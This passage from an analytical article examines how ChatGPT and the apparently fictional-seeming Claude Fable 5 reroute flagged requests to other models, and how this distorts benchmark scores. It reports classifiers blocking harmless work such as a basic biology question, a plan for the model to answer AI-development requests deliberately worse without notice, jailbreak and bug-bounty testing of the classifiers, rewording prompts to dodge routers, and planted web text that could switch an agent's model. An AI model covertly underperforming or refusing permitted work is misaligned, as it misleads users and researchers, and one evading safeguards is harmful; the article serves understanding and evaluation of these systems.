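Paying users objected that they had chosen one model and received another. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who called the model menu "basically UI theater". When OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit that November, the thread drew more than 1,200 comments, many about the safety router. According to The Decoder, people reported being rerouted after complaining about work or describing a fight in Dungeons & Dragons, and they asked for a way to turn the router off. Some neurodivergent users said they relied on a stable model to organise their thoughts. A few thousand angry posts are poor evidence of what most users wanted, as The Decoder noted, because most people never open the model menu, though users who don't know they have been switched to another model can't object to it.

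The argument for overriding a user's choice of model is strongest when the user is in the most danger. A person in the grip of a delusion may prefer GPT-4o because it agrees with them, so their preference is weak evidence of what is good for them. If users could turn the router off, some of the people it is meant to protect probably would. OpenAI also had reason to think GPT-4o was riskier, because the clinicians judged its answers worse in all three categories.

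These reasons for overriding a user's choice of model don't justify hiding the switch, because OpenAI could still label the answer. A label might upset someone in crisis by revealing that an automated system had flagged them, and it would help others find wording that avoids the router. OpenAI evidently came to accept these drawbacks in at least some cases. By November, users who had selected GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 were seeing answers marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". Anthropic later built visible notices into its own fallbacks. The model named in OpenAI's label, GPT-5.1 Thinking mini, is a reasoning model, but the October release note had named GPT-5 Instant as the destination. Either OpenAI had changed the destination again, or it was sending different kinds of flagged messages to different models.

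A switch in the middle of a conversation can also be jarring. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, running each scenario five times per model. The models differed mainly in how they balanced caution against engagement, so someone who complains that GPT-5 is "cold" may be reacting to its caution. But each conversation involved only one model, so the results don't show how a person feels when a more cautious model takes over for two messages and the original then returns.

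Wrongly flagging some adults is hard to avoid because real crises are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a hypothetical classifier recognises 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag 9,995, so about 96% of the reroutes would be false alarms. OpenAI describes the same problem with the system it uses to count such conversations, where it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases.

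A provider could reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid missing one suicidal person, if the only harm from a false alarm is a slightly stiff reply. Some of the reroutes that annoyed users may not have been errors, since a policy covering "emotional topics" would include an affectionate message to a persona. The objection about consent is therefore weak for people in danger and much stronger for everyone else. The objection about notice applies to both groups, because a user who knows about the switch can at least take it into account when judging the answer, or ask the question elsewhere.

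### How often a conversation stays with one model

Even a low rate of rerouting could affect many conversations. If each message independently has a 5% chance of being rerouted, as in the earlier example of fallbacks, a 20-message conversation has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of staying entirely with the chosen model. The 5% is only an illustration, because OpenAI estimated how common distress is in its October post but didn't give a rate of rerouting.

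In practice, reroutes cluster because the messages in a conversation are not independent. Someone who writes about a suicidal friend will probably still be writing about them in the next message. The router also uses earlier messages, so one alarming sentence can affect how it treats a harmless one that follows. A person going through a bad month will also have several such conversations, while other users have none.

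Suppose instead that reroutes occur in only one conversation in ten, and that another model answers half of the messages in those conversations. The overall rate is still 5% of messages, but 90% of conversations stay entirely with the chosen model, and in the rest the other model writes about ten of the twenty answers. A count of rerouted messages would be the same in both cases, but the difference would matter for a study of GPT-4o's effect on vulnerable users, because GPT-4o would have written only half of the answers in the conversations most relevant to it.

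### Changes in 2026

The rollback of December 2025 ended the rerouting of distressed conversations for free and Go users. According to The Decoder, OpenAI defended this by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better safety scores. The argument is reasonable if the October policy still applied, because that policy already sent distressed users of the automatic setting to the Instant model, and free users now started there. It also depends on GPT-5.2 Instant handling these conversations as well as the reasoning model OpenAI originally chose for them.

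On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, along with GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the original GPT-5 models. OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but the total included free users, who could not choose it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some users protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o and found that people discussed both access to the model and how its behaviour had changed while it was still available.

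GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT removed the sharpest conflict over rerouting, since users could no longer select that model and receive GPT-5. Outsiders could also no longer measure in ChatGPT how rerouting had affected GPT-4o's users. GPT-4o was still available in the API at the time, but tests there would not include ChatGPT's router.

OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT handles risk without changing the model. In May 2026 it introduced safety summaries, short notes about worrying signs in a user's earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company's updates improved safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that ran across several conversations. Two people can therefore send the same message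 to the same model and get different answers because their earlier conversations differ, and a tester with a new account has no earlier conversations for ChatGPT to draw on.

ChatGPT's responses can also depend on the user's age. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating whether each account belonged to someone under 18, using signals such as the account's age and the times of day it was active. If the system is unsure, it applies the restrictions for teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Since August, these accounts have automatically received a version called ChatGPT for Teens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI presents this version as a set of protections, so it may not involve a different model. Like safety rerouting, it can change the answers users get without their choosing it, but it applies to the whole account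 instead of a single message.

Age prediction also places some adults in the teen version by mistake, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported. They can reverse this by verifying their age with a selfie or an identity document, which can mean giving up some privacy. They get better notice than GPT-4o users got in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an adult whose account moves to the teen version receives an email and a prompt to verify, and the account settings show the current age category.

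The age category is another setting for testers to record, because a researcher who opens a new account gives the system little information about their age and could test the teenagers' version by accident. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media and technology for children, told The Indian Express (*ChatGPT for Teens promises safer AI*) that a meaningful test has to use the product that teenagers use, not "a model in isolation over an API". In October 2026, his organisation published its own tests of ChatGPT for Teens, which it called an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

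## Sending risky requests to a weaker model: GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Fable 5

ChatGPT's safety router moved sensitive conversations to a model that OpenAI expected to answer better. Developers have instead sent requests about hacking or dangerous biology to a less capable model. A weaker model is less useful to an attacker, and an honest user still gets an answer instead of a refusal. OpenAI did this with its coding tool Codex in February 2026, and in June Anthropic made it central to the release of Claude Fable 5.

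### Codex in February 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company used automated classifiers to look for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. The checks applied to whole accounts, so flagged developers could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex for harmless work too, though they could regain it by verifying their identity. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

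When OpenAI began rerouting requests, only an alpha version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a notice to users. OpenAI promised to add notices to its other clients within days. API request logs also recorded which model had answered. Until the notices were added, someone using the ordinary version of Codex could have mistaken GPT-5.2's code for GPT-5.3-Codex's.

OpenAI expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but it published no count of wrong flags. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that security professionals might be affected while the company calibrated the classifiers. A commenter on Hacker News blamed some of the wrong flags on a bug, apparently fixed by then, but gave no number either. For some later models, OpenAI may temporarily revoke a customer's API access if suspicious traffic exceeds a threshold. Requests then return an error, which is harsher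 than an answer from a weaker model but impossible for the customer to miss.

### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to vetted partners who defend critical software. It released Fable 5 to the general public with additional safety classifiers, which can stop the model from answering.

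The new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing model), and frontier AI development. Anthropic uses "frontier AI development" narrowly here, giving as examples pipelines for pretraining large models, infrastructure for distributed training, and the design of AI chips.

Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model sooner. Most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5, including harmless ones, were sent to a weaker model. Anthropic later said that it would otherwise have had to delay the release for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. The restrictions mainly affected biologists, while other users benefited from the earlier release.

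The classifiers have to be hard to evade, because an attacker who gets past them reaches a model with all of Mythos 5's skills. One of Anthropic's outside partners tested Fable 5 with harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, and the model complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. An external bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test, which is more worrying because real attackers would have much more time.

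### After a flag

In the web, desktop and mobile apps, a flagged request went automatically to the most recent Claude Opus model, which at launch was Opus 4.8. A notice told the user which model had answered. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back to Fable 5 from the model menu. The flagged message remains in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it before retrying.

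At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Because the apps stay on Opus after a flag, Opus could write a larger share of the answers. In a hypothetical set of 100 sessions, 96 have ten answers each and no flag. The other four have 40 answers each, and Opus writes the last 20 after a flag. Opus then writes 80 of the 1,120 answers, or about 7%, even though only 4% of the sessions contain a fallback. The rate could also vary widely between users, from nearly every session for a virologist to none for a novelist.

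In the API, Anthropic blocked flagged requests by default, and no second model replied. The response carries the code 200, which normally means success, along with a stop reason of "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the block comes before any output, the answer is empty, so software that checks only for error codes could show its user a blank message.

Developers can opt in to a fallback by letting Anthropic's servers retry the request on another model or by having their own software do it. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's launch-day guide for developers, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warned that no setting turned this on for a whole account, so every request had to include it. If a developer forgot to add it to a "regenerate" button, a user could get an answer from Opus, press the button and receive a refusal. When several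 agents share a task, each falls back separately, so Opus may write one part of a program while Fable 5 writes the rest.

If Opus, the fallback model, is overloaded or the customer has reached their usage limit for it, the API skips the retry and returns the refusal.

The system card also mentioned "some Claude interfaces", unnamed, in which fallback to Opus was automatic and customers could not turn it off. These interfaces recorded a session event for each fallback. By the autumn, Anthropic's help page described a setting called "Switch models when a message is flagged", which was on by default and worked in all the company's apps, including its coding tool, Claude Code. When a user turns it off, a flag pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model by hand. This is useful to anyone who needs to know that Fable 5 wrote every answer, because no other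 model then answers a flagged request unless the user sends it to one.

### Flags from text the user didn't write

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, material from connected services and Claude's memory of earlier conversations. Someone who asks for a summary of twenty papers may get it from Opus instead of Fable 5 because one of the papers describes how a toxin works, even if the request itself is harmless.

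This makes tests harder to repeat. A tester who sends the same prompt a week later may get a different model because the web search returned different pages. To reproduce the result, the tester would need to save the search results, files and memory contents along with the prompt. In principle, someone could also plant text on a web page to switch any Claude agent that reads it to the weaker model.

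### How the API records a fallback

Anthropic gives developers much more information about a switch than ChatGPT's users had in September 2025. The June version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* described three records. The "model" field names the model that produced the returned message. A fallback block in the answer marks the point where one model took over from another. A usage record lists every attempt, which in Anthropic's example were Fable 5 with no output and then Opus 4.8 with 264 output tokens.

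The fallback block is the easiest of these to notice, but it doesn't appear every time Opus answers. For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that took over, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. Fable 5 never receives these requests, so it doesn't decline them and the API adds no fallback block. A researcher who counted only the blocks would underestimate how much Opus had written. In June, sticky routing applied only when the API returned the whole answer at once. According to the later version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, it also applies to streaming, in which text appears as the model writes it.

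A classifier can also stop Fable 5 mid-answer. With streaming, Opus reads Fable 5's partial answer and continues it, so the user gets one answer written by two models. The first event in the stream still names Fable 5. Without streaming, the API discards the partial answer and Opus starts over without seeing it. Developers usually choose streaming for how it displays answers, but here it also changes what Opus reads and probably what it writes.

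Anthropic's documents conflicted on what happened when the classifier blocked a streamed answer before any text had appeared. Bricken and colleagues wrote that the retry was "invisible" and produced no fallback event, but according to the June documentation, the answer would begin with a fallback block. Testers could avoid the problem by using the usage record, which Bricken and colleagues recommended as reliable in every case.

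All these records go to the developer's software, and the developer decides what to show users, as with Microsoft's Foundry router. Testers who use Inspect, the testing framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), have to decide whether to name fallback models for Fable 5. If they don't name any, Inspect records a refusal.

### The safeguard users couldn't see

In its launch post, Anthropic described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever Opus answered instead. The post didn't mention the safeguard for frontier AI development, which appeared on page 13 of the 319-page system card.

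A comment in *System Card*, a Hacker News thread from launch day, preserves the original wording. Anthropic had introduced interventions to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests aimed at frontier AI development, and these would "not be visible to the user". Unlike in a fallback, Fable 5 itself still answered, but deliberately less well. A session with such an answer would have counted as one without a fallback.

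Anthropic added the restriction out of concern that Fable 5 could help other developers build powerful AI without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted an automatic safeguard to stop the developers most willing to ignore the terms. Hiding the safeguard would presumably make it harder for these developers to evade. If they saw a notice, they could keep rewording the request until the notice disappeared, but if they only got a mediocre answer, they might conclude that the model isn't very good at the task.

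The critics objected most strongly to this concealment. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is "categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the plan "shockingly hostile". Others worried about the effect on academics who benchmark the model or do AI research in the public interest.

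The worry about benchmarks is hard to answer. If a university group had tested Fable 5 on designing a distributed training system and gotten poor results, it could not have known whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had suppressed it. The API would have named Fable 5 as the author either way. Anthropic expected the safeguard to leave the vast majority of AI research untouched, and it may have been right. But researchers could not check whether they were among the exceptions, so anyone affected by mistake would not have known to complain.

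Anthropic gave way within two days. Late on 10 June, it announced that requests for help with frontier AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. On 11 June, it revised the system card to say that this safeguard, like the others, triggers a fallback to an Opus model. It also removed a footnote about the alignment properties of models with the earlier safeguard. The cover is still dated 9 June, so two copies of the card with the same title and date can describe different routing policies, and readers can check the changelog to see which version they have.

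The change also applied to the API. Bricken and colleagues had listed three refusal categories on launch day, and the June documentation added a fourth, "frontier_llm". Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger it. A researcher whose work triggers it still loses Fable 5's help, but knows to leave the result out of a study of Fable 5.

Anthropic later made it more expensive to probe the classifiers by rewording flagged requests. In June it did not charge for refusals that came before any output. By September it was charging for them in three categories: biology, frontier AI development and extraction of the model's reasoning, which the distillation safeguard covers. Anthropic said it wanted to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and that these categories had the fewest false positives. Users who are wrongly flagged in these categories now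 pay for the refusal, and pay again if Opus answers.

### The new biology classifier

Fable 5's first release lasted three days. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. On 2 July, Harvey (2026) reported in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* that the model had returned with new guardrails. Geeky Gadgets' *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* described the new measures as stricter and as adding friction for some users in coding work.

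Biology questions had caused problems from the start. The day after launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was moved to the weaker model. A day later, Fable 5 answered the same question normally. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier overnight, but one repeated question isn't enough to rule out other explanations.

Dangerous biology requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones, even for a good classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Anthropic also expects capable attackers to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, so an innocent explanation in the prompt is only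 weak evidence that a request is safe.

Anthropic trains the classifier using written rules about what to allow and what to block, which it calls a constitution. Over several weeks, it rewrote the rules to describe the exempt harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. It introduced the new version on 6 August. Users could expect far fewer fallbacks when asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the classifier, and Anthropic still didn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

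In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Its effect on the launch figure of 5% of sessions can't be calculated, because Anthropic hasn't said what share of all fallbacks concerned biology. The update would have removed about 43% of all fallbacks if half concerned biology, but less than 9% if a tenth did. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "generally" still trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but didn't publish the rate of missed requests. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether the classifier became more accurate or just flags fewer requests of every kind.

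The second model also changed. According to Anthropic's help page, which Constellation Research quoted in June, the apps re-ran blocked requests on Opus 4.8. By the August announcement, blocked biology requests were going to Opus 5, a newer and more capable model. Biology users could get better answers both because Fable 5 answered more of their questions and because a stronger model answered many of the rest.

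### Different rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have their own classifiers and fallbacks, which Anthropic describes in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The table gives the rules for Anthropic's apps in autumn 2026.

| Flagged topic | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
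| Frontier AI development | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Distillation | An Opus model | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

Where a risky request goes depends on what each model can do. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the kind of long biology research that could create serious risks, so Opus 5 can take over Fable 5's biology requests. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology and needs a classifier like Fable 5's, so its flagged requests also go to Opus 5. In cybersecurity, some of Opus 5's requests go to Opus 4.8.

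At launch, every fallback went to the most recent Opus model. Under that rule, releasing a stronger Opus would automatically have given flagged users more capability in the areas Anthropic wanted to restrict. Choosing a fallback model for each topic avoids this, but a test of "Fable 5 with fallback" now has to cover at least two fallback models.

The rules for distillation also differ between the apps and the API. Anthropic's help page lists distillation among the topics on which Fable 5 falls back to Opus. In the API, Anthropic recommends no fallback for requests to extract the model's reasoning, so a refused request stays refused even when automatic fallback is on. Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt instead.

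### The same name by date and platform

Suppose clinic staff asked Claude Fable 5 to explain a patient's liver test results. On 10 June, the app would probably have moved the question to Opus 4.8 and notified them. Through the API, the clinic's software would probably have received a refusal unless its developer had opted in to a fallback. On 7 August, the app would probably have let Fable 5 answer.

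On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, the old classifier could still have checked the same question that day. Anthropic updated its own apps and developer platform first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms "to follow". If the classifier flagged a request on Bedrock, the customer also had to send the retry, using a credit token described in AWS's documentation. These differences required no change to Fable 5's weights.

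The customer's status can matter too. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers the model with its cyber safeguards but without its biology and chemistry safeguards. Its launch post calls this arrangement Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. Anthropic says its work to reduce wrong blocks on Opus 5 and 5.5 includes considering "account trust signals". As with ChatGPT's safety summaries, results from a new test account may therefore not hold for established customers.

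Developers who use the API can set part of the routing policy. At launch they had to name a fallback model, and Opus 4.8 was the only one available. Later documentation adds a "default" mode, in which Anthropic chooses the model based on the category of the refusal. Anthropic doesn't publish these choices for each model, and it may change them without any action by the developer. It recommends that customers name the model themselves if they want to pin one that their application "has qualified". Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted choices for Fable 5. A hospital that had tested both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 could name Opus 4.8 to make sure no third model answered, but it couldn't control when the classifier triggered.

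Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again as one model with two levels of safeguards (Anthropic's *System Card*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the same fallbacks for the next version, with cybersecurity requests going to Opus 4.8 in most apps and biology requests to Opus 5. Because Fable has improved with each release while its cybersecurity fallback has stayed at Opus 4.8, a user of the newest version whose security question triggers the classifier gets a larger drop in capability than a user of Fable 5 did in June.

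## How testers scored Claude Fable 5 when another model answered

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In June 2026, the model behind Claude Fable 5 received three scores on it. Anthropic got 94.1% by testing Mythos 5, which has the same weights without Fable 5's added safeguards. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, got 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.6% when every refusal counted as a failure.

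The first score is the best guide to what the model itself can do. The second applies to customers who have turned on fallback, and the third to those who haven't.

### Anthropic's choice of model for each test

For each test in the system card, Anthropic (2026) chose either Mythos 5 or Fable 5 "depending on context". Fable 5's scores include the answers Opus 4.8 gave as its fallback. The table shows some of the results.

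| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| FrontierCode Diamond (hard coding tasks) | Not reported | 29.3% | 13.4% |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 62.7% | Not reported | 59.3% |
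| ProgramBench (rebuilding a program from its compiled file) | 84–93% | Not reported | 79–88% |

The safeguards made almost no difference on the first two tests, but on Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos 5. Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of trials, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. If the other trials went as well as they did for Mythos 5, the trials with a refusal scored about 18 points lower than they did with Mythos 5 (3.7 ÷ 0.209). Over the full test, Opus 4.8 is only about 5 points behind Mythos 5. The classifiers may have flagged tasks at which Opus 4.8 is unusually weak, or taking over a half-finished task may be harder than starting one. Chance may also explain part of the gap.

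Anthropic left out Fable 5's ProgramBench score because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task. It reported that Fable 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on FigQA, which asks about figures from biology papers, but didn't say by how much. The system card's life sciences chapter gives results only for Mythos 5, which few biologists could use. Those results include a score of 69.2% on a gene-activity data test from the biology software company LatchBio.

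In the areas where the safeguards mattered most, the published score is usually for the model without them. That is the right choice for judging how dangerous or capable the weights are. But a hospital comparing products probably couldn't buy the model that scored 62.7% on HealthBench, and Fable 5's own score may have been closer to Opus 4.8's 59.3%.

Anthropic's labels don't always identify the model clearly. It reports 67.1% on OfficeQA Pro, a test on old US Treasury documents, under the name Mythos 5, but says it ran the test with the safety classifiers on. It gives one result for "Fable/Mythos 5" on its finance tests. Two days after the launch, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on the charts for three other tests.

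Anthropic published two cybersecurity results for Fable 5, one with a fallback model and one without. According to the system card, Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8, because classifiers detect the tasks and Opus 4.8 takes over. For the chart in its launch post, Anthropic used a mode that blocks requests without a fallback, and it wrote that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on such tasks. An attacker using Anthropic's apps would get roughly Opus 4.8's hacking ability, which is more than the chart suggests.

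### An audit with the safeguards on

Anthropic's main alignment audit tested Mythos 5 without the new safeguards. AI models ran about 2,900 investigations, inventing scenarios to draw out bad behaviour such as helping with fraud or deceiving users. Anthropic acknowledged that this audit didn't measure the effects of the classifiers or of switching models, so it added a smaller audit of Fable 5 as the public would use it.

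The smaller audit compared Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and the older Sonnet 4.6, each behind the classifiers Anthropic was using in early June. Fable 5 could fall back to Opus 4.8. The investigator was a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.8, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It followed only the instructions designed to elicit misuse. It ran about 440 investigations on each model, with at most 50 actions in each investigation. Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than the other two models. Opus 4.8 took over in more than half of Fable 5's transcripts.

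This part of the alignment assessment comes closest to testing the product, and its most useful result is the fallback rate. Anthropic had reported fallbacks in less than 5% of ordinary sessions. But people trying to misuse Fable 5 may usually end up talking to two models, so an audit of Mythos 5 alone would miss much of what they receive.

It is less clear why Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8, since Opus 4.8 answered so many of Fable 5's flagged requests. Fable 5 may have handled the unflagged requests more safely, or switching models may have disrupted attempts to manipulate the model over many turns. Anthropic doesn't separate these effects. The helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 also scored the transcripts, so some of the answers it judged came from a closely related model.

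The smaller audit covered only misuse, so it can't show whether Fable 5 becomes more or less honest when Opus 4.8 takes over, or how often the classifiers stop harmless requests. In the main audit, Mythos 5 refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, but Fable 5's users also faced the classifiers.

### Artificial Analysis: one blended score

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release and named Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, and ranked first, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5. That score includes answers from both models, because Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions.

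The 8% figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of less than 5%, because the first is a share of tasks, the second is a share of sessions, and the questions were different. The rate also varied within the index. It was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, a set of office tasks involving work such as documents and spreadsheets (Artificial Analysis). A law firm and a chemistry department could therefore get quite different mixtures of the two models from the same product.

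On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53% with fallback, and Opus 4.8 alone scored a little under 46%. If Opus 4.8 also got about 46% of the questions diverted to it right, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points. In that case, Fable 5 would still have led with 49% if the diverted questions had counted as failures. But if Opus 4.8 answered all of them correctly, Fable 5's own answers earned 44%, which is less than Opus 4.8 scored alone. Fable 5's lead probably doesn't depend on the fallback, but the published figures aren't enough to be sure.

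Anthropic's own score for Mythos 5 on the same exam was 59.0% without tools. Some of the 6-point gap must come from how the two companies ran the exam rather than from the fallback, because Opus 4.8 also scored higher in Anthropic's test, at 49.8%.

### Vals AI: what happened on GPQA Diamond

Vals AI turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8 because Fable 5 refused so many API requests, especially in biology and cybersecurity (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). This mainly affected Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA and two broad knowledge tests, MMLU Pro and MMMU.

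*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI also calculated scores that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, this lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the original score (37.62 of 93.18 percentage points).

The two scores also imply that Fable 5 refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. Opus 4.8 correctly answered 37.6% of the test's questions after Fable 5 refused them, and Fable 5 itself got 55.6% right, so it can't have refused more than the remaining 44.4%. If Fable 5 was as accurate on the questions it answered as Mythos 5 was on the whole test, it answered about 59% of the questions and refused about 41%, and Opus 4.8 got about 92% of the refused ones right.

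The score of 55.56% thus mostly measures the classifiers, and doesn't show that Fable 5 knows less science than the 93 models ranked above it. But a developer who hasn't turned on fallback would get correct answers to only a little over half of such questions.

The blended score of 93.18% is less than a point below the score for Mythos 5, and it doesn't reveal that another model answered about two questions in five. The switch barely affects the score because Opus 4.8 is almost as good at GPQA. Anthropic considers the test saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished, and plans to stop reporting it. On FrontierCode Diamond, where Fable 5 is 16 points ahead of Opus 4.8, sending an extra 40% of tasks to Opus 4.8 at random would lower the score by about 6 points.

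With fallback off, Vals AI's overall index barely changed, falling from 75.14% to 74.92%. A customer who looked only at the index would have missed the large drop in scores on questions like those in GPQA.

For agents, a refusal can also waste work the model has already done. LatchBio tested the later Fable 5.1 on its biology benchmarks, and on all but one, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. When it refused mid-analysis, it had typically already run four commands. LatchBio advises users to enable a fallback so they don't lose their progress.

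### Agents' Last Exam: separating the two models

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) scored the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone separately from those in which Opus 4.8 took part. The benchmark has more than 1,000 long professional tasks from 55 fields and was developed with over 250 industry experts. The evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, which recorded each model switch in a separate log event and not in the answer, so they had to search the logs to sort the tasks.

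According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 15.8%. When the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. Over all tasks, Fable 5 with its fallback scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%.

Leaving out the tasks that another model answered gives a cleaner measurement of Fable 5, but the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than average. The resulting score is therefore of little use unless testers score the other models on the same tasks.

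The reported figures are not quite consistent. According to the article, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which would make the overall pass rate 0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%, one point below the reported 22.0%. For the rate to be 22.0%, only about 15% of the tasks could have been diverted. Rounding could change that share to 13% or 17%, but not to 35%.

The cause may be that the figures cover different sets of tasks. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* describes two leaderboards, one with all tasks and one without those that need commercial software or paid data. The 35% might come from one and the pass rates from the other. Alternatively, the evaluators may have counted every task with a refusal towards the 35% but used a narrower definition of "diverted" for the 17.6%. Neither explanation is confirmed, so the 35% is best treated as a rough figure.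 GPT-5.5 ranks above Fable 5 on both the separate and the combined score.

GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on all tasks than on the ones Fable 5 handled alone, so it must have passed about 24% or 25% of the diverted tasks. If both models' scores cover the same sets of tasks, the diverted tasks were no harder for GPT-5.5 than the others, and Fable 5's lower score on them probably came from the switch to Opus 4.8.

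The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, didn't produce a verified score. Anthropic keeps all prompts and outputs from Fable 5 for 30 days to help detect new jailbreaks and reduce false alarms. Anthropic promised not to train on this data, but the foundation didn't want to hand over its private questions, which are useful only while developers haven't seen them. The foundation said it would publish results if it could run the tests without handing over the questions.

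### The same tests after the classifier changed

Anthropic added a new cybersecurity classifier before Fable 5 returned from its suspension. Two groups reran their coding tests after the return, so their results show more directly than usual how a change in routing policy affects a score.

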